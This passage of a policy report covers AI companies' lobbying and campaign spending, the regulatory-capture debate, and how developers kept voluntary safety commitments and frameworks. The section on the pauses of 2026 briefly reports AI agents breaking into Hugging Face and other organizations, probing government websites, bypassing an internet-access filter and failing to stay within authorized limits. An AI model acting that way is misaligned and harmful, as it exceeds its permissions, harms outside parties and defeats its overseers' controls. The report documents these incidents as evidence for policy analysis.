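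A similar problem may affect OpenAI's totals. PYMNTS's *AI Regulations Bring Deluge of Lobbying Efforts to DC* (2025) cites a *Financial Times* count of $1.8 million for the first half of 2025, while other reports of the filings imply about $1.2 million. None of this proves how POGO reached its number, but $5.79 million is the safer figure because anyone can reproduce it from the three filings.

### Who paid for the election campaigns

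Leading the Future started in August 2025, using a method borrowed from the cryptocurrency industry. Its backers planned to raise an intimidating sum, spend it against candidates who wanted strict rules, and support friendly candidates in both parties. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) describes a main super PAC with one affiliate for Democrats and another for Republicans. A linked nonprofit, Build American AI, runs policy advertisements.

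The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and their firm gave Leading the Future $50 million, according to Reuters. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife Anna gave $25 million. The group opposes rules that "unduly constrain or delay AI development". Charlie Blaettler of Guardrails Alliance, a political group formed to oppose Leading the Future, accused industry leaders of wanting to "pay lip service to regulation" while funding campaigns against candidates who support it.

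OpenAI replied that the Brockmans gave as individuals. Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, said the group wanted a "responsible national regulatory AI framework". A donor can consistently want one federal law and oppose state laws. But the criticism is harder to dismiss because the group's first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator behind the RAISE Act. The final version of that act resembles SB 53, a law OpenAI now claims to have supported. In the group's defense, the bill still banned the release of dangerous models when the campaign against Bores began in November 2025.

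Meta set up its own political committees, so its spending, unlike Brockman's gift, was a company project. *November 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and Lennett, 2025) reports that one of them, the American Technology Excellence Project, pledged "tens of millions" of dollars to state candidates friendly to AI. *AI Boom on K Street* (Moore, 2026) puts Meta's planned spending at $65 million. States have written the American laws on catastrophic AI risk, so their elections may matter as much to Meta as those for Congress.

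Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action in February 2026 and another $20 million in July. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026) treated the first gift as money for a group that backs candidates. In July, Anthropic (2026) said that its ban on election spending covered both gifts. The February announcement described the money as funding for public education and policy work but did not mention such a ban.

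The restriction limits what Anthropic's money can pay for, but the money may still help the campaigns indirectly. If Anthropic pays for a group's policy work, the group can ask other donors to pay for its election work. Hindustan Times' *Why Anthropic doubled its AI policy funding to $40 million* reports that Dario Amodei also gave $1 million directly to a linked super PAC and that several employees together gave $2.15 million in one quarter.

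Elon Musk spent far more than either network, over $445 million on elections according to NDTV Profit. Much of it supported Republicans generally, so it is poor evidence of what he wanted on AI. The same caution applies to the Brockmans' giving. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026), in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, put the couple's total at $50 million, twice what they gave Leading the Future, with most of it going to Republican campaigns.

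### How the candidates fared

At least 41 of the 48 congressional candidates backed by Leading the Future won, with two races still uncalled when NDTV Profit reported. Ten of Public First's 17 candidates won. This comparison makes Leading the Future look more successful than it was, because many of its candidates ran in safe seats. Sledge found that, by late October, only 5 percent of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. The expensive races were mostly primaries, where parties choose their candidates.

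| Race | What the networks did | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| New York's 12th district, Democratic primary | Leading the Future spent $8 million against Alex Bores; Public First spent $15 million for him | Bores lost |
| South Carolina, Senate | Leading the Future spent over $4.1 million for Darline Graham, a Republican | Graham lost |
| Colorado's 8th district | Public First spent $600,000 against Gabe Evans, a Republican | Evans lost to Manny Rutinel, who had backed state AI laws |
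| California, House race | Public First gave $3 million to a committee supporting Scott Wiener, the author of SB 1047 and SB 53 | Wiener won |
| North Carolina's 1st district | Leading the Future spent $509,000 on Laurie Buckhout's Republican primary | Buckhout lost the general election |
| Alabama's 2nd district | Public First spent $960,000 on Rhett Marques's Republican primary | Marques lost the general election |

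Both networks lost expensive races, and Public First lost the Bores race despite outspending its rival almost two to one. Graham lost in a heavily Republican state during a Democratic landslide, so her defeat is weak evidence of how voters there saw AI. UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* gives a higher figure for what she received than NDTV Profit does.

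Some headlines exaggerated the AI industry's losses by combining them with those of cryptocurrency companies. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, found that the side backed by the two industries lost nine of the first twelve competitive races called. Those losing campaigns cost $74.7 million, but more than $64 million of that was cryptocurrency money spent on one Senate race in Ohio.

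The donors also could not count on the support of candidates who won. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who won the governorship of Florida and then came out in favor of state AI rules that the group's funders oppose. The spending may have been more useful for scaring lawmakers than for gaining allies. The Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'* quotes Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, who argued that the group wanted to "intimidate" lawmakers into avoiding AI safety altogether. Bores's defeat might have had that effect, but the backlash to it weakened the threat. Brockman dropped a planned second gift of $25 million after many OpenAI employees objected, and the investor Ron Conway said he would not give again.

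### The regulatory capture argument

Regulatory capture means shaping regulation to serve the regulated firms rather than the public. Andreessen gave an influential version of the argument that AI companies want this in his essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, published in June 2023, a few weeks after Sam Altman asked the Senate for a licensing agency. He borrowed a comparison from the economics of regulation, in which Baptists supported bans on alcohol because they thought drinking was wrong, while bootleggers profited from the bans. Andreessen accepted that some people who feared AI were sincere, but he thought some company heads were bootleggers, who would make more money if licensing protected them from startups and open-source competitors.

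That October, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Altman, Amodei and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis of trying to capture AI regulation, and warned that frightening the public would lead to rules against open models. Hassabis rejected the charge. In October 2025 David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of using fear as part of a strategy to capture regulation, and blamed it for state regulation that he said hurt startups.

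Audit and licensing rules can protect established AI companies from new competitors, even if the companies' leaders sincerely believe in the rules. Suppose a yearly audit costs every developer $2 million. A company with $5 billion in revenue would spend 0.04 percent of it on the audit, while a company with $10 million would spend 20 percent. A license requirement could hurt newcomers more, because an established company can keep selling its products while a newcomer waits for permission.

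Amodei answered Sacks with a post about Anthropic's cooperation with the Trump administration, and pointed out that SB 53 exempts companies with less than $500 million in revenue. Anthropic (2026) repeated in February that transparency rules should cover only companies building the most powerful models, and argued that effective regulation means "more scrutiny of companies like ours, not less". This reply works well for the company with $10 million in revenue, which would pay nothing for the audit. It works less well for a well-funded challenger about to cross the threshold, and for organizations that fear losing access to open models if the original developer stops publishing them.

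The accusers had interests too. Andreessen's firm invests in AI startups and in OpenAI. Meta was publishing open models when LeCun made his accusation, and Sacks worked for an administration that wanted to stop state AI laws. Neither their interests nor Anthropic's show who is right, because whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon depends on what the model can do.

Research on AI policy suggests that capture may weaken or prevent regulation, whereas Andreessen worried about rules strict enough to exclude competitors. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts about how companies influence regulation. The experts most often mentioned setting the agenda, followed by direct advocacy. They worried mainly that capture would produce weak rules, no rules, or rules that favored some goals over others. The interviews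 record expert opinion and do not measure how often capture happens.

Henshall similarly reported that companies often sounded cooperative about regulation in public but tended to push for permissive or voluntary rules in closed-door meetings. If that is typical, the usual danger is that companies use their warnings to get into policy discussions and then argue for weaker rules than the warnings seem to require.

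### Which explanation fits the record?

The warnings might be sincere, they might be a bid for commercial advantage, or they might be both. Each explanation predicts different behavior.

| Behavior | Sincere warning | Bid for advantage | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exemptions for small firms | Spare firms whose models pose little danger, but cover any dangerous model | Resist exemptions, or offer them only to firms that are not serious rivals | Spare firms that are neither dangerous nor serious rivals |
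| Support for costly rules | Accept binding duties even when they hurt the company | Support rules that cost rivals more, or that the company already meets | Accept real costs, provided rivals bear them too |
| Private lobbying | Ask for much the same rules as in public | Ask for weaker rules than in public | Support the goal but bargain over cost and control |

#### Exemptions for small firms

The developers that asked for regulation usually asked lawmakers to spare small firms. Altman did so in 2023, and OpenAI's September 2026 proposal covered only a few well-funded laboratories. This counts against the simplest theory of regulatory capture, in which large companies seek rules that would burden startups with paperwork.

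A frontier developer's support for exempting startups does not settle whether self-interest explains its position. Most startups are its customers or build products on top of its models, so it loses little by sparing them. A better test is whether it wants the law to cover a small company that trains a dangerous model, as someone worried mainly about catastrophe should, even if that company's revenue is low. Under SB 53 such a company would be exempt from the heaviest duties, but legislators may have accepted that compromise to spare startups, so the exemption is weak evidence of what any developer believed.

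#### Support for costly rules

Anthropic has the strongest record of supporting rules that could hurt its business. In 2024 it offered to share liability after a catastrophe if its safety plan was inadequate. In July 2026 it asked for civil penalties and for government power to slow or block the release of dangerous models. By then the government had briefly shut down two of Anthropic's models over security concerns, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Gives $40 Million to AI Regulation Group* (2026). A company that had just lost sales to a government shutdown would not normally ask for a law allowing shutdowns.

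Self-interest could also explain Anthropic's position. A company at risk of sudden government action may prefer a law with published tests and a right to challenge the government's decisions. Anthropic also uses its reputation for safety to attract customers, and rules that make competitors copy its practices would protect its investment in that reputation. The same July statement asked for tighter controls on chip exports and action against "distillation attacks", in which one developer trains its model on the outputs of another company's model. Both measures would hurt Chinese competitors, but they might also reduce the spread of dangerous capabilities, so they fit all three explanations.

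OpenAI's record looks more like self-interest. It supported demanding rules when Congress had no bill to enact them, opposed a milder bill when California was ready to pass it, and supported mandatory rules again in 2026. The break-in at Hugging Face may have changed the minds of OpenAI's leaders, but it also made new rules more likely, and any company has a reason to help write rules it expects to face.

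Meta fits neither side of the regulatory capture argument very well. It spent the most on lobbying and fought SB 1047, but it did not promote fear of catastrophe to win a license for itself. Its conduct is easier to explain as ordinary resistance to rules that would make open models riskier to publish.

#### Private lobbying

Companies' private requests to government would be the best test of self-interest, because a company has less reason to manage its public image when making them. They are also the hardest to find. A rare example, OpenAI's 2022 white paper for European officials, is evidence of self-interest, although the requests TIME described did not concern catastrophe.

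Anthropic's July 2024 letter on SB 1047 suggests mixed motives. It asked for limits on the state's power to act before harm occurred. Those limits would have saved Anthropic money and trouble, but the request could also have reflected an honest judgment about untested precautions. Neither the letter nor the later lobbying filings show how much each reason mattered.

A mixed motive therefore fits Anthropic best, but partly because almost any compromise looks like a mixture of conviction and calculation. The clearest evidence against a mixed motive would be Anthropic privately asking to weaken a rule it supports in public, or supporting a costly rule that its competitors would escape. Its promise in September 2026 to admit outside evaluators without waiting for other companies is a modest example of the second.

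For OpenAI, the answer also depends on whose motives one considers. Brockman warned Congress about AGI in 2018, when OpenAI was a nonprofit with no commercial product to protect. Eight years later, he helped fund a campaign against an author of safety legislation, and OpenAI employees objected so strongly that he backed out of giving more.

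## What did the developers promise, and did they keep the promises?

The developers were best at keeping promises about work they already did, such as testing their models and describing what the models can do. They did worse on the main promise with a deadline. In 2025 and 2026, the leading companies loosened their most demanding promise, to stop if they could not make a model safe. Yet OpenAI and Anthropic halted some work in the summer of 2026, after their models broke into other organizations' computers.

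### The White House commitments

On July 21, 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI accepted eight commitments at the Biden White House. Eight more companies, including IBM, Nvidia and Palantir, followed in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. xAI is not among the sixteen companies.

The full text is in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). Each company promised to:

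- have its own staff and outside experts attack its models to find dangerous behavior, a practice known as red-teaming, and look especially at biological, chemical and cyber risks and at whether a model can copy itself;
- work toward sharing information about risks with governments and other companies, and join a forum for doing so;
- protect the weights of unreleased models, which are the numbers a model learns in training and which a thief would need to run it;
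- reward outsiders who report flaws;
- develop ways to mark AI-generated sound and images;
- publish a report on each significant new model, including its limitations and safety tests;
- give priority to research on bias, privacy and other risks to society;
- build AI that helps with problems such as climate change and cancer.

Some of the commitments are concrete, such as limiting access to model weights to people whose jobs require it and running a program to detect insider threats. Others are so vague that a company could hardly break them, such as the promise to "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams". The commitments set no deadlines, and nobody is assigned to check compliance. The companies intended them to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force.

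The scope was also narrow. Commitments that mention particular models apply only to those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". Read literally, this meant that a company that caught up with its rivals without passing them did not have to report on its new model. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that the September version covered models more powerful than the signatory's own best, which closed much of that gap.

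Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit industry association, the same month they signed. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. The Forum gave its members a way to keep the promise to share information, and it publishes technical reports on how to put safety frameworks into practice. It has no power to stop a member from releasing a model.

### Bletchley and the testing agreements

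Britain held the first international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. On the second day, ten governments, the European Union and companies including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI discussed testing. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) records that they recognized the importance of working together to test the next generation of models for dangers to national security and society. Governments accepted a growing role in making sure outside evaluations took place before and after release.

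The UK government presented the testing agreement reached at Bletchley as a move away from letting companies alone judge whether their models were safe. But the published statement does not commit any company to hand over a model, and its only near-term goal is for Britain's new AI Safety Institute to be ready to test the next generation of models. In April 2024, Politico reported that three of the four major developers that had agreed at Bletchley to testing before release had not yet given the institute the agreed access, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. If the report was right, the companies had promised more in private than the statement shows. Without the private terms, outsiders cannot tell whether the companies were late or had never agreed to a date.

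OpenAI and Anthropic made firmer arrangements in August 2024, when each signed a memorandum of understanding that gave the US AI Safety Institute, a body within NIST, access to major new models before and after release. The American and British institutes then tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release, and published their findings in November and December 2024.

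Those two tests are unusually good evidence that companies kept a promise, because the government bodies that received the access reported it themselves. But the tests cover only two models. Wang and colleagues found that by the end of 2024, only two of the sixteen White House signatories, OpenAI and Anthropic, had public evidence of sharing non-public information with the government.

### The Seoul commitments

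Companies made more exacting commitments at the next summit, in Seoul on May 21, 2024. Sixteen companies signed at first, including Mistral of France, the Chinese company Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) and xAI, which had not signed the White House list. Each promised to publish a safety framework by the following summit, which France held in February 2025.

AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the requirements for the frameworks. A company would assess a model's risks before releasing it and, where appropriate, before and during training. It would set thresholds at which a severe risk became intolerable, explain how it chose them, and describe how it would keep each model below them. It promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the model below those thresholds.

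Every signatory had therefore promised to stop under some conditions. But each company set those conditions for itself, with input from its home government only "as appropriate". Companies could also change their approach if they explained the reasons publicly. They could withhold details that were commercially sensitive or whose release would increase risk, though they were supposed to share these with trusted bodies such as governments.

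Outsiders can check two of the requirements. It should be possible to tell whether a model has crossed a threshold, and a company that changes its approach must say why. Later audits found weaknesses on both points.

### How the White House commitments fared

Wang and colleagues produced the most detailed audit of the 2023 promises. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the original wording, and scored all sixteen signatories on each indicator. They accepted only information that the companies themselves had released by December 31, 2024. Two researchers scored each case independently and agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, about 76 percent. The whole team settled the rest by discussion.

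| Share of indicators met | Companies |
|---|---|
| 83% | OpenAI |
| 80% | Anthropic |
| 77% | Google |
| 73% | Microsoft |
| 67% | Amazon, Meta |
| 53% | IBM |
| 50% | Nvidia, Salesforce |
| 43% | Cohere |
| 37% | Adobe, Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI, Stability AI |
| 13% | Apple |

The average score was 53 percent. Every company reported what its models could do, which also helps advertise them. The commitment to mark AI-generated sound and images had the highest average score, 92 percent, but half the companies made no models that generate sound or images and mostly passed by default.

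Protecting model weights had the lowest average score. Eleven companies, including Meta and Nvidia, scored zero on it, and none met all three indicators. The paper gives the average as 17 percent in the abstract and 22.9 percent in the results. Since the other five companies met at most two indicators each, the average can't be higher than about 21 percent, so only the lower figure fits the data. The next lowest average was 34 percent, for rewarding outsiders who report flaws. That result is harder to excuse, because a reward works only if people know about it.

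These scores measure what companies disclosed, which may differ from what they did. A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence. A company might protect its model weights well without disclosing how, partly because the details could help a thief. Apart from the reports on new models, the companies had not generally promised to publish proof of what they were doing. The scores can also overstate what a company did. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it had partnerships with two child safety groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

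A high score also doesn't show that the promise changed anything. The first seven signatories averaged 69 percent, and the eight that signed in September averaged 45 percent. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group already worked in ways that suited the commitments. Members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74 percent, against 41 percent for everyone else. Most members met one indicator by belonging to the Forum, but that added only about three percentage points to their scores, which explains little of the gap. Size and existing safety teams are more likely explanations than membership.

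Journalists at MIT Technology Review had tried a simpler check in 2024. They asked the first seven signatories what they had done, and six answered. According to Wang and colleagues, the replies showed more progress on red-teaming and watermarks than on sharing information and public reporting, which broadly matches their own audit.

### Who met the Seoul deadline?

The number of companies that met the February 2025 deadline depends on whether any published framework counts or only a complete one. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, applied the stricter test to the original sixteen signatories and found that ten, including Meta, xAI and Mistral, had not publicly fulfilled every part of the commitment. Six companies received an F, and the highest grade was Anthropic's B-minus.

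Four more companies had signed by then. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an undated list of all twenty, shows eleven with a framework, including xAI's draft. Seven had published nothing, while IBM had summarized its existing practices and Samsung had written a policy for AI that runs on its devices. The number of published frameworks had reached twelve by May 2025, according to *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025). In November, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) still listed eight signatories that had not kept the promise, including all three Chinese ones.

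OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft all published something, and most of the companies that missed the deadline were smaller or outside the United States. Those companies included two prominent developers, Z.ai and Mistral. More than a year after the deadline, reviewers for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against large-scale risks from technology, found that Z.ai still had no framework and told Mistral to publish a full one.

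On the looser test, a company could meet the deadline by publishing a framework that committed it to very little. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, a risk management nonprofit, graded all twelve frameworks against 65 criteria, many of them adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 percent. The median was 18 percent.

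Low marks were likely, since nuclear operators have had decades to develop their methods and AI companies only a few years. But Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company would score 54 percent if it copied its peers' best practice on each criterion. Some AI company had already written down each of those practices, so the immaturity of the field doesn't explain the gap between 18 and 54 percent.

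The frameworks were weakest on the parts that matter most when a company has to decide whether to stop. No company scored above 25 percent on stating how much risk it would accept, and many used words such as "severe" without saying how to measure severity. That falls short of the Seoul text, which calls for thresholds clear enough to tell whether a model has crossed them. Most frameworks also used phrases like "may consider" for important steps such as a pause, and often left unclear who had the final say. Some companies had weakened their frameworks without publishing a clear justification, though the Seoul text calls for one.

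Stelling and colleagues warn that even a company with a strong framework may not follow it in practice. *Third-party compliance reviews* makes the same point and proposes that outside reviewers check whether companies follow their own rules. By May 2025 Anthropic and G42, an Emirati company, had promised to commission such reviews. In September 2026 six companies promised more by agreeing to accept outside auditors in a voluntary White House accord.

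### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers more than written promises. For the July 2026 edition, seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, including testing, governance and preparation for AI that could escape human control. They used public documents, press reports and a questionnaire that five of the companies answered. Each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute averaged the grades.

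| Area | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | C+ | C+ | C+ | D+ | D- |
| Current harms | B- | C | C | D- | F |
| Safety frameworks | B- | C+ | C | C- | D |
| Existential safety | D+ | D+ | D | F | F |
| Governance and accountability | B | C | C- | D+ | F |
| Information sharing | B+ | B- | B- | D+ | D |
| **Overall** | **C+** | **C** | **C** | **D+** | **F** |

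Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each received a D-minus overall, and DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Since the previous edition in the winter of 2025, OpenAI's grade had fallen from a C-plus and xAI's from a D, while Meta's had risen from a D. The industry was weakest on existential safety, meaning preparation for AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. The reviewers credited some research and monitoring but called the efforts "entirely inadequate".

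OpenAI's 83 percent for the White House commitments is compatible with its C here. Wang and colleagues checked whether the public record contained any evidence of each promised step. About eighteen months later, the index's reviewers judged how good the steps were by an absolute standard.

The ranking of the companies is more trustworthy than their letter grades, because a panel worried about catastrophic risk may grade strictly, which would lower every grade without changing the order much. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic AI risk and that several panelists share its concerns. One panelist, Sneha Revanur, founded Encode, which co-sponsored California's SB 1047.

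Mistral had a different complaint, which does affect the ranking. It told Axios that the index penalizes companies whose models anyone can download, because their customers decide which safety controls to add. Such models do work that way, but that doesn't make a framework any harder to write, so it doesn't explain why Mistral had not published the full one it promised in Seoul.

The Future of Life Institute also concedes that it cannot verify what companies report and has to assume that official documents are truthful. Its reviewers can therefore mistake secrecy for carelessness, or a well-written policy for a careful company. Because the institute stopped collecting evidence on June 3, 2026, the grades do not reflect the break-in at Hugging Face or the pauses that followed.

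### Google's late safety report

In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, without the safety report that developers usually publish with a new model. Tulsee Doshi, a product leader for Gemini, told TechCrunch that the release was experimental and meant to gather feedback. She said Google had already tested the model for safety and would publish the report once the model was generally available. Google published a short report about three weeks after the release and a fuller one later in April.

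In August, sixty British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organized by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google told TIME that it was fulfilling them and that outside testers, including Britain's institute, had checked its models, Gemini 2.5 among them.

Google did not miss a deadline, because neither set of commitments includes one for reports on individual models. The White House text calls for a report on every significant public release of a model within its scope, and the Seoul text calls for public transparency about how a company assesses risk. Neither text makes Google's distinction between experimental and general releases. People who used Gemini 2.5 Pro in its first three weeks faced whatever risks it carried, even though Google called it experimental. If a company can postpone a report by calling a release experimental, the promise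 no longer guarantees that the public learns about a model's dangers before using it.

### OpenAI's clause about rivals

OpenAI revised its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, in April 2025. The new version lets the company adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. Critics saw this as the start of a race to the bottom.

In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI set conditions for adjusting its safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, and it would announce the adjustment publicly. It would also have to judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm, and it would keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

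This argument has some merit if the two models are close substitutes. If a rival already gives everyone a model that explains how to attack a power grid, OpenAI's refusal to answer the same question protects few people. But a second model with weaker safeguards may be better at the task than the first, easier to use or available to far more people.

The problem grows if several companies reason the same way, because each can point to the others and the least careful developer ends up setting the standard for all of them. Stelling and colleagues found that several frameworks measured risk relative to competitors, and warned that this could weaken standards across companies. OpenAI's promise to remain more protective than the rival would slow that decline. But OpenAI itself would judge whether it had met the conditions, and the Future of Life Institute's reviewers noted that the company's leaders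 can overrule its internal safety advisers.

### Anthropic's pause pledge

Anthropic made the best-known promise to stop in its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. From the first version in September 2023, the company promised to pause training or delay release whenever its safety measures fell behind its models' capabilities. Anthropic dropped that pledge in a new version that took effect on February 24, 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic replaced the pledge with a promise to publish roadmaps of its safety goals and regular reports on risk.

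Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that stopping alone would not help anyone while competitors were racing ahead. Anthropic argues that if careful developers drop out, careless ones will decide how the technology develops. Dario Amodei made a similar argument to the Senate in 2023. His later call for the government to have the power to block dangerous models is also consistent with the company's position, since that power would bind its competitors too.

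The new version exempts the company when it is in a close race, which is when the pledge mattered most. A company far ahead of its rivals loses little by pausing, but one in a close race is tempted to cut corners. Outsiders valued the old promise because it was supposed to hold then. Competitors were also racing in 2023, when the company made the promise, so it had reason to foresee the difficulty.

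The change is also hard to reconcile with the promises made at Seoul. Anthropic published its new policy and gave reasons, as the Seoul text requires when a company changes its approach. But the promise not to develop or deploy a model whose risks exceed the thresholds has no exception for competition. Anthropic could correctly reply that it still sets its own thresholds, but this also shows how little the promise restricts a company.

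The Future of Life Institute's reviewers concluded that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic, had weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally, and they urged Anthropic to restore its pledge. They still gave Anthropic's framework the highest grade of the nine companies, partly because it commits the company to outside audits.

By the summer of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind had all endorsed the idea of slowing or pausing frontier development. The institute found that each endorsement depended on several well-funded companies in several countries, including China, stopping at the same time on terms they could verify. A company can endorse a pause on those conditions with little risk of having to carry it out. None of the three offered to go first or defined what would trigger or end a pause.

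### The pauses of 2026

Within weeks of the index's publication, the companies began to stop work without waiting for each other, starting with OpenAI. On August 7 it said it could not rule out that the then-unreleased GPT-6 Astra would reach the "critical" level for cyberattacks, the highest in its framework. It suspended any internal work on the model that did not meet stricter controls, according to Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026).

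On August 18, a month after learning that its agents had probably broken into Hugging Face, OpenAI announced that it had also paused some reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and reward, for two weeks. The paused training was meant to prepare its latest models for release. OpenAI delayed its largest planned training run until August 28, as it explained in *Path to Astra* (2026).

On July 30, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organizations during tests the company had set up wrongly. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on August 31, it said it had halted outside evaluations of its models' hacking skills and paused the riskier parts of its reinforcement learning for several weeks.

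OpenAI's broadest pause came in September. On September 20 an agent in training bypassed a filter on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. The company stopped that training run and said it would pause all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models until it had better safeguards, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The Associated Press instead linked the pause to incidents over the summer in which agents probed US government websites.

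A few days later, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. The model had not reliably stayed within its authorized limits in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that month that his company had also delayed a model over safety and security concerns.

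These decisions count against the claim that competition prevents any company from stopping alone. OpenAI gave up a flagship release in the same weeks that Anthropic launched one new model and Google announced another. The companies have also applied extra safeguards when a model reached, or might have reached, a biological threshold in their frameworks. Both actions suggest that the companies did not treat their promises purely as publicity.

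But the pauses are mixed evidence that companies keep their promises. The August 7 pause is the best evidence, because OpenAI acted before release, when a model approached a threshold the company had set in advance. The others followed embarrassing failures, at least one of which had already harmed another company. Most were partial and lasted only weeks. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on September 3, six days after its largest training run resumed. The companies decided for themselves what to stop and when to restart.

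In February 2026 Anthropic withdrew a pledge that might have required it to pause training. Six months later, it paused some training anyway. The withdrawal still made its decisions harder to predict. Under the earlier policy, outsiders could work out when Anthropic ought to stop and object if it didn't, but by August they had to wait for the company's announcement.

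## What makes a promise enforceable?

A promise is enforceable if someone outside the company can detect a breach and penalize the company for it. Most of the developers' promises since 2023 meet neither condition. California, New York and the European Union have attached penalties to some of them, but by early December 2026 there was no public record of a developer paying one.

Suppose a company publishes a safety framework promising to test every major model before release to see whether it could help with biological weapons. The company then releases a model without running the test. The consequences depend on which rules apply.

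| Arrangement | Who can act | What they must prove | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare pledge, or the White House accord of 2026 | Nobody | — | None |
| Federal consumer protection law | FTC | A claim likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to them | Usually an order first, then over $50,000 for each violation of the order |
| California's Unfair Competition Law | Attorney general and some other public prosecutors; private parties who lost money or property | An unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practice | $2,500 per violation in public cases, plus court orders |
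| Executive Order 14110 (until January 2025) | Federal government | A willful failure to report | $10,000 and a year in prison |
| California's SB 53 | Attorney general | A departure from the company's own framework, among other breaches | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Attorney general | Much the same as in California | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
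| EU AI Act | European Commission | An intentional or negligent breach of the Act | 3 percent of worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is greater |

### Pledges without sanctions

If the framework is only a pledge, skipping the test breaks no law. The pledge is not normally a contract either, because the company made it to the public and received nothing in exchange. Employees, customers and journalists can embarrass the company, but only if they learn that it skipped the test.

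The White House accord of September 29, 2026 has the same weakness. According to NDTV Profit, President Trump signed it with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that the companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, and that Trump would name someone to oversee the arrangement. Mike Johnson, then House Speaker, called the commitments voluntary. According to ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026), Trump said they were "morally" binding when asked whether they were binding.

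Adding an outside auditor improves on the promises of 2023, because the auditor might notice the missing test. But the accord has no legal force, so a company could ignore the auditor's findings or drop the audit.

The chemical industry tried something similar. In 1989, the main American chemical trade association adopted a program called Responsible Care, five years after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Members had to follow codes of practice on pollution, safety and emergency planning, but the program had no explicit sanctions for those that didn't.

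King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the program reduced pollution. They used the toxic emissions reports that American factories must file with the Environmental Protection Agency, covering 1987 to 1996, and weighted each chemical by its toxicity. They then compared each plant's emissions with those expected from a plant of its size in its industry. By this measure, members improved more slowly than other companies while the program was running.

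King and Lenox think this happened because members could enjoy the program's good name without doing the work. Their study was observational, since companies chose whether to join, and the dirtier ones were more likely to do so. It also can't measure gains in areas such as emergency planning, or any influence the program had on companies outside it. A handful of AI developers under constant press attention may also find it harder to free-ride than a chemical company in a crowded industry. But King and Lenox could detect the problem only because federal law already required every large plant to report its emissions, and no comparable public record exists for the safety tests that AI companies run.

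### When a broken promise is a deceptive claim

Federal law prohibits "unfair or deceptive" business practices, and the FTC has long applied it to companies' voluntary promises. In the best-known case, the agency accused Facebook, now Meta, of breaking its privacy promises to users, and in 2012 the company accepted an order governing its conduct. In 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating that order.

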